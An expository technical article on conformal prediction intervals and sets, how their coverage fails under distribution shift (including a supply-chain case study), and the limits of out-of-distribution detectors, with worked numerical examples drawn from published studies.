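Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into intervals, or sets of classes, that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Softmax scores and ensembles offer no such guarantee. The guarantee requires calibration cases that are exchangeable with the new case, but no assumptions about the model's accuracy or the data's distribution. Distribution shift usually breaks exchangeability.

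### Building the interval

Most developers use split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into training cases and calibration cases. Suppose a hospital has a model $f$ that predicts how many days a patient will stay. To build intervals that miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the time:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled calibration cases that play no part in training.
2. Run the model on each one and record the size of its error, $R_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
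3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new patient, report the interval $f(x) \pm R_{(k)}$, where $R_{(k)}$ is the error from step 3.

With 19 calibration patients and a 90% target, $k = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 2.5 days and the model predicts a stay of 6 days, the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With fewer cases, $k$ is larger than the number of calibration cases $n$, and the interval is infinite.

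To prove the guarantee, add the new patient's unknown error to the 19 calibration errors. If the 20 patients are exchangeable, so are their errors, because none of these patients influenced the model. Ignoring ties, the new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the sorted list. The interval contains the true stay exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which means that it ranks among the 18 smallest of all 20. The chance of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

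$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

and ties can only raise the coverage. A bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals. If the calibration cases had been part of the training data, their errors would usually be too small and the intervals too narrow.

The basic method gives every patient an interval of the same width. To make the width vary, a developer can divide each calibration error by an estimate of how hard that case is, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, then multiply the quantile of these scaled errors by the new patient's estimate. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the developer builds the estimate without using the calibration cases.

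Full conformal prediction avoids setting cases aside, but it usually has to refit the model for every candidate answer, which is rarely practical for a large network.

### Sets of classes

For a classifier, the developer replaces the error with a score that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The simplest such score is one minus that probability. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.7, the prediction set for a new case contains every class the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

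Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, which is the sum of the class probabilities from the most likely class down to and including the true class. Suppose the calibration threshold is 0.9 and a new image has class probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.6, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, so the set contains the first two classes, whose totals are below the threshold. If the top class had a probability of 0.95, its total would exceed the threshold, and the rule, applied strictly, would give an empty set.

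Higher coverage can require much larger sets. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, applied APS to a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The sets averaged 3.2 classes at 90% coverage, 6.9 at 95% and 25.8 at 99%. Set sizes also depend on softmax scores, which can be misleading. Two test images had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, but the true class ranked first for one and 27th for the other. Rescaling the APS score with a measure computed from the raw class scores reduced the average set at 99% coverage to 22.9 classes but made almost no difference at 90%.

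### Uses in medicine and drug discovery

Conformal methods have worked well in several medical studies where the test cases resembled the calibration cases. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* applied them to a model of multiple sclerosis, with calibration data from 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. The share of wrong predictions closely matched the chosen error rate across a range of settings. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, prediction sets with coverage targets of 95%, 90% and 80% included the true cell type in 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% of cases, and most sets contained only one type.

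*Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (Badkul and Xie, 2025) covers a harder problem from drug discovery, predicting how strongly molecules with unfamiliar core structures bind to proteins. At a 90% target, split conformal intervals covered 91% of the true values, while intervals from Monte Carlo dropout covered 16%. The conformal intervals were about 11 times as wide, however, and dropout was at a disadvantage because its intervals had not been recalibrated. Badkul and Xie's own method, which scales the intervals using disagreement within the model, also reached 91%, with a similar average width. Its coverage stayed near 90% for both narrow and wide intervals, so users could treat a narrow interval as a sign of an easier case.

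Prediction sets with the right coverage can still be unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes the experts would consider unlikely.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guaranteed 90% is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration cases and the new case, but a hospital usually draws its calibration cases only once. With 19 independent cases, the intervals' true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in 12 gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, so developers should use far more than the minimum number of cases.

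Coverage can also meet its target on average but fall short for one group. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, standard conformal sets left out the true class for 490 of 4,900 chest X-rays. Overall coverage was exactly 90%, but it was 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, which guarantees average coverage within each group if that group's calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. For the reason given earlier, no version of conformal prediction can guarantee 90% coverage for a particular patient without further assumptions.

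After a distribution shift, even average coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved models of chronic kidney disease from a public research dataset to hospital records, and coverage fell to 22–25% against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave prediction sets with a single answer for at least 99% of patients. A doctor could take such a small set as a sign of certainty, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

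Elections provide a milder example, since eastern counties tend to report first. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, used 1,119 counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict the 2020 change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. Standard 90% intervals contained the true change in only 74.3% of those counties.

The most dependable repair is to collect new calibration cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends a representative calibration set for each new setting, such as a different clinic. The hospital can keep the same model and repeat steps 2 to 4. The guarantee then applies to new patients who are exchangeable with the new calibration cases. Other repairs need fewer new labels, or none at first, but each depends on a further assumption.

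### Weighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight old calibration cases by the density ratio from the earlier accuracy formula, $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proved that the coverage guarantee still holds with these weights if the ratio is known and the relation between input and answer has not changed.

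To see why, suppose someone hands over 20 patients' records without saying which patient is the new one. If the patients are exchangeable, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to $w(x)$ instead, so calibration case $i$ gets the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new input. The developer sorts the calibration errors as before and adds up their shares until the total reaches 90%. The new case's own share counts as an infinite error, because its true error is unknown.

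Suppose 19 calibration cases have weight 1 each and the new case has weight 3. The calibration cases then make up only $19/22 = 86\%$ of the total weight. This falls short of 90% even with all 19 errors included, so the interval is infinite and the method in effect abstains. If the new case had weight 2, the calibration cases would make up 90.5%, and the half-width would be the largest of the 19 errors. With weight 1, the half-width is again the 18th smallest error.

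Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8%.

The ratio is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate it without labels for the new inputs by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, up to a constant that cancels. In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. But that experiment had only five input features, and the researchers designed the shift so that the relation between input and answer stayed the same.

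Images are much harder. Rafferty and Rajan's network could tell four X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly. A classifier that accurate would push $\hat p$ close to 1 for most new images, making their weights enormous and most intervals infinite. Even in the wing experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probability at 0.99. The cap keeps the weights finite, but they are then no longer the true ratio that the guarantee requires.

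Unequal weights also mean that the interval depends on fewer calibration cases. A common approximation for the effective number is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

If 90 of 100 calibration cases have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 5.5, the effective number of cases is about 31, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. The effective number can be only a rough guide to this variation. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the variance of coverage differed by a factor of about two across three shifts with the same effective number. To protect against an unlucky calibration set, a developer can set a higher coverage target for the weighted method, as *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes.

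Weighting can also correct for label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weighting each case by how much more common its class has become. This could help when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.

Weighting inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between input and answer. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested conformal methods on pancreatic cancer patients from a different cohort. One method, with a 95% coverage target, covered 84.7% of patients with or without a correction for covariate shift. Nearly all its prediction sets contained a single subtype, so they did little to allow for the classifier's mistakes on the new cohort.

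### Bounding the loss of coverage

When data drift over time, a developer may know only that recent cases are more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues allow any weights between 0 and 1, provided that the developer fixes them in advance, and prove a limit on how much coverage the drift can cost. For independent cases,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

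Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the source of case $i$ and the source of the new case. This is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two sources, so it is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no overlap.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases. The 49 recent ones come from the same source as the new patient, and the 50 older ones come from a source at a distance of 0.2. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most $2 \times 50 \times 0.2/100 = 20$ points, so a 90% target guarantees only 70% coverage. Giving each older case a weight of 0.1 lowers the maximum loss to $2 \times 5 \times 0.2/55 = 3.6$ points, but the effective number of cases falls from 99 to about 59, which makes the interval's width less stable.

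In practice, nobody knows the distances, so the developer has to judge whether the drift is slow enough for the bound to be useful. The bound describes the worst case, and coverage can even rise if the new errors are smaller than the old ones. One common choice multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. Coverage can then fall by up to 37 percentage points 100 steps after an abrupt change, and by up to 5 points after 300 steps.

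Barber and colleagues tried these weights on 3,444 morning records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of the transfers, and most of the shortfall came in a noisier stretch in the middle of the records. Weighted intervals covered 89.0% but were 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. As a check, they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, and the ordinary intervals then covered 89.9%.

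### Adjusting intervals as answers arrive

If the true answers keep arriving, the developer can correct the intervals without a model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working rate $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

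Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and the step size $\gamma$ sets how fast the method reacts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The working rate therefore holds steady when there are nine hits for every miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. A similar argument applies above one, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The total of all the updates is therefore limited. If $m_T$ is the share of the first $T$ intervals that missed, then

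$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but the bound can take a long time to become useful. With the values above and a starting rate of 0.1, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. For daily stock prices, 10,000 predictions take about 40 years. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound but makes the width of the intervals vary more.

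Coverage recovered much faster than this in practice. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive method performed well on all of them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, intervals with a fixed error rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% over windows of 500 trading days.

A method can reach 90% coverage over the long run with useless intervals, for example by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. Developers should track interval widths and coverage over short periods as well as the long-run rate. Gibbs and Candès extended the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) so that it adapts to changes in the size of the shift, and they proved bounds for shorter periods. Both versions need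 a steady supply of correct answers, which a hospital may not have if it takes months to confirm a diagnosis.

### A supply chain during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied how conformal prediction failed on business records during the pandemic. The data came from SALT, a supply-chain benchmark with eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or the plant that would supply an item. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it.

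Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020. He used half of the orders from February to July 2020 to calibrate 90% APS sets and the other half to check them. The test used orders from after July 2020. Each task had at least 35,000 calibration cases, so chance variation in calibration cannot explain the results. The table gives averages over 50 models per task, differing only in random seed. The last column gives the most influential input's share of the total influence on the model's predictions.

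| Prediction | Classes | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Loss in points | Top input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
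| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

The averages hide large differences between seeds. For shipping points, the median model still covered 89.9% of orders, but a minority of models failed and pulled the average down. For sales groups, the median model covered only 0.5%.

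When Lee repeated the experiment within 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points. Ordinary drift therefore seems unlikely to explain the large losses, although the training period in this check was shorter.

Lee attributes the worst failures to heavy dependence on one unstable input. For shipping conditions and sales groups, that input was the order's document number, and the training and test data shared almost no document numbers. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one input, the sales organisation, but its values overlapped much more. Across the eight tasks, the top input's share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. Standard tests detected distribution shift in all eight tasks, so they could not identify which ones would fail.

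The top input's share could be a useful warning sign, but the evidence is limited. With eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Adding eight tasks from other fields gave a similar correlation of 0.85. But only two of the added tasks lost more than 15 points, and Lee's proposed cut-off of 40% flagged one of them. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and small neural networks (0.43). Document numbers were presumably also new in 2019, when coverage held up, so dependence on them cannot be the whole explanation.

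Lee concludes that the models in the three worst tasks became confidently wrong, since their predictions grew more certain as coverage collapsed. The scoring rule may have contributed to the collapse, because under a strict reading of APS, a very confident model can return an empty set even when its top answer is right. Accuracy on shipping conditions was 12 points higher in the test period than the validation period, which is hard to reconcile with a model that had become wrong about most orders. A developer who finds a collapse like this should check the accuracy and count the empty sets before deciding what to fix.

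Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions and 15.5 for payment terms, but only from 0% to 2.2% for sales groups. These results come from a single seed, and none is statistically significant after correcting for testing three tasks.

Adaptive conformal inference recovered far more coverage: 48 points for shipping conditions, 60 for payment terms and 72 for sales groups. But the prediction sets for sales groups then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible groups, too many to help anyone choose the right one.

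## Flagging inputs unlike the training data

A larger prediction set doesn't help when a patient has a disease that the classifier never learned, because it only adds wrong answers. An OOD detector is meant to flag such cases from the input alone. It gives each input a score, higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and flags any input whose score falls below a threshold. Most research on detectors concerns semantic shift, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, though some researchers also try to detect covariate shift.

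### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the confidence that a classifier already produces:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The energy score uses the raw class scores $s_k$ instead:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

The energy score is a smooth version of the largest class score, which is also a common detector, known as max logit. Suppose one image gets class scores of 4, 2 and 1, and another gets 1, −1 and −2. The differences between the classes are the same, so the MSP is 0.84 for both, but the energy scores are 4.17 and 1.17. If familiar images usually have energy scores above 3, the second image looks unfamiliar even though its confidence is normal. But training doesn't guarantee that familiar images will score higher, because log loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and would be the same for both images.

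Other detectors use the network's features $h(x)$, the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k\,\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 4, while one only 0.5 units away on the second has a squared distance of 25 and so counts as far more unusual.

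A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs without class labels. It can score a new input by its log-likelihood, $S_{\text{gen}}(x) = \log p(x)$.

### How many flags are right

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC and by FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold $t$ accepts 95% of familiar ones:

$$\text{FPR95} = P\big(S(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ unfamiliar}\big), \qquad P\big(S(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ familiar}\big) = 0.95$$

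A "false positive" is therefore an unfamiliar input that passes as familiar, and lower values are better.

Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 60%, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495, and catches 40 of the unfamiliar ones. Only 40 of its 535 flags (7.5%) are correct, and it misses 60 unfamiliar inputs.

A better detector wouldn't help much with the false alarms. With an FPR95 of 1%, it would catch 99 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but five out of six flags would still be wrong, because the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar inputs. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more misses. If a new scanner made half of the inputs unfamiliar, 2,000 of the original detector's 2,250 flags would be right. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be unchanged, so a buyer also needs to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs will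 be.

A flag also gives little indication of what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar images. A hospital would have to look at the flagged X-rays to find out whether they show a new disease or came from a new scanner.

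### What the scores really measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not fix most of these detectors, because their scores do not measure the probability that an input came from a different source than the training data. MSP and energy measure how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are.

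A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the classifier's output separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones in a benchmark called ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

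Larger networks had similar trouble. The group tested 14 ImageNet classifiers against three sets of unfamiliar images. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for max logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%.

A classifier's features can fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs because the classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. Its training did not require it to tell dogs from cats, and when they showed it dogs, the features of the two animals almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

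Li and colleagues used an oracle test on four ImageNet networks to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both, then measured its AUROC on new images. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images to train on, but even with them the classifier could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The result still suggests that real detectors using these features will struggle on the harder sets.

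Much of the rest of the error came from irrelevant features. When the group kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular unfamiliar set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife, so a developer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing the directions.

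*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. Classifiers trained with examples of the unfamiliar class had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched them. The study also shows that a poor score can come from a badly built test. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the detector's training data included them, so it was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

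### Outlier exposure

If a classifier lacks the information to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a natural remedy is to show it some. Outlier exposure adds a set of outliers $D_{\text{out}}$ to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all $K$ classes when it receives one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

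The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using other small photographs as outliers. It improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But accuracy fell on familiar images, and by more than 10% on images of the same ten classes that came from other collections or had added damage such as blur. The network had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual, including unusual pictures of classes it was trained on. For the hospital with a new scanner, this loss of accuracy would outweigh the better detection. The study tested only one small network with one set of outliers, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere.

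Another option is to add an extra class for "anything else". The group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This approach can work when the developer knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

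### Why more data shrinks epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble or a Bayesian network might seem better suited to the task, since epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be high where the model lacks knowledge. Li and colleagues object that it measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, which falls as familiar data accumulate. Consider a network whose last layer multiplies the features by weights $w$. With $n$ training cases, the uncertainty in a class score is roughly

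$$\text{Var}\big(w^{\top}h(x)\big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,h(x)^{\top}A^{-1}h(x)$$

where $A$ measures how much an average training case reveals about the weights. With 100 times as many familiar cases, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 10 for every input, familiar or not. In the limit it reaches zero, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. The group trained such a last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and as the training set grew, its ability to detect unfamiliar images fell towards that of an ordinary network.

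This argument assumes that the data eventually determine every weight, so that $A$ has an inverse, which is not always true. In the earlier example of handwritten digits, the corner pixels were always black, so no amount of training data reduced the uncertainty about their weights. A Bayesian network can therefore stay uncertain about an input that differs in a direction in which the training data never varied, but this does not protect it against a dog whose features look like a cat's.

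### Why a better generative model can be a worse detector

A generative model seems to address the question directly, since it estimates how common an input is in the training distribution. But the probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on how common it is elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, inputs should rank by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator.

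Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect generative model of the familiar data assigns low density to values far from 0 in either direction, so it flags −2, even though that value is much more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar. This model's AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 ranks larger values as more unusual, which happens to be the correct ranking, and its AUROC is 0.92.

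The same thing happened with real features. The group fitted a bell-shaped cluster to each ImageNet class, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a generic one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit got worse. A diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use, detected unfamiliar wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it had never trained on them.

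Likelihood can also depend on irrelevant details. Suppose half of a training set is dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half is cats, split evenly among 10. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns these frequencies will assign a much lower likelihood to an ordinary dog than to an ordinary cat.

### When detection is possible in principle

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no method that trains only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every possible distribution of unfamiliar data.

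To see why, suppose 10% of familiar X-rays and 50% of X-rays showing a new disease are blurred. If the disease affects 1% of patients, then among 1,000 patients there are 99 familiar blurred images and 5 unfamiliar ones, so the detector should accept blurred images. If it affects half the patients, there are 50 familiar blurred images and 250 unfamiliar ones, so the detector should flag them. The training data contain nobody with the disease and are the same in both cases, so the detector must treat blurred images the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

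Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every unfamiliar input is the same unknown number in that range. The training data contain no information about which number it is. A detector that accepts 95% of the range will accept the unknown number in 95% of possible cases, which is no better than guessing. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% in that case.

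They also found assumptions that make detection possible:

- If a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the detector can accept anything closer than that to a training case. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough data it will accept nearly all familiar ones.
- If the two sources don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate, then few inputs lie close to the border, and a similar method works.
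- If familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) and have a density, the detector can accept everything that lies between training cases. The density matters because a convex shape alone is not enough. If nearly all the familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, straight lines between training cases miss almost all of the edge.

If there is a gap or the densities are smooth, a developer who knows a limit on the spread of the familiar inputs can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough. Without that limit, the method still succeeds given enough training cases, but no single sample size works for every problem.

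A developer cannot confirm any of this from familiar data, because the gap depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet. The gap must also exist in whatever representation the detector uses. Photographs of dogs and cats are easy to tell apart, but the gap between them had disappeared in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

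### Very different inputs and broad pretraining

Detectors work well on some inputs very different from the training data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. The table gives the lowest FPR95 any detector achieved on each set of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO (checked by hand to exclude ImageNet classes) | 16.9% |
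| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because a developer would not know in advance which detector was best for each set. But the plant and texture sets may contain a few objects from ImageNet classes, which would make the detectors look worse than they are.

The researchers built the last set themselves from 655 photographs in ImageNet's test data that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These images are harder to flag than typical unfamiliar ones because people had already mistaken them for known classes when ImageNet was assembled. Across eight classifiers, the best FPR95 was 64.4%.

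Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. The best of these had an FPR95 of 71.8%. When a language model supplied names of similar things missing from ImageNet, such as related species, the best result fell to 51.3%. With the correct names of the objects in the test, it fell to 6.0%. The model's features therefore held most of the necessary information, but the detector needed the correct names to use it. Li and colleagues similarly found that the useful features depend on the unfamiliar data.

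Broad pretraining helps because a model trained on more varied images has more features that might separate a new class from the old ones. In the 14-model test, MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 83% for a ResNet-18 and 56% for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining is useful, but found that the oracle's error for that model was still above 5%. They also noticed an especially large improvement in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs came. Those models had probably been trained on similar images, so the test was easier.

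The benefit can vanish on specialised images. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial photographs, detectors built on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, performed poorly even on a relatively simple task involving almonds. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared CLIP with newer models, scoring each image by the model's confidence across the class names. CLIP accepted 8.9% of the NINCO images, which are ordinary photographs, when the familiar data were photographs of pets, but 99.8% when the familiar data were satellite images. The best model also changed with the task. PE-Core, one of the newer models, beat CLIP on pets, with an FPR95 of 1.6%, but did much worse at telling handwritten digits from letters, with 60.8% against CLIP's 10.3%.

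### Flagging likely mistakes instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch the model's mistakes, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would reject about four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

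Even a perfect OOD detector misses mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated one for two types of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar data. With new classes, where every answer is wrong, it missed more than 7% of the networks' mistakes in most tests. It missed a larger share with damaged images and with images altered to fool the network. The share missed would be much larger in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the classifier gets all of these wrong, along with 5% of the familiar inputs. The classifier makes 595 mistakes, and the perfect detector catches 100 of them.

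The choice of target also affects how to read other results. Li and colleagues report that detectors for a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of at least 95% on sentence pairs taken from image captions. But those pairs pose the same question as the training data, so if the model answers most of them correctly, a user would want the detector to accept them.

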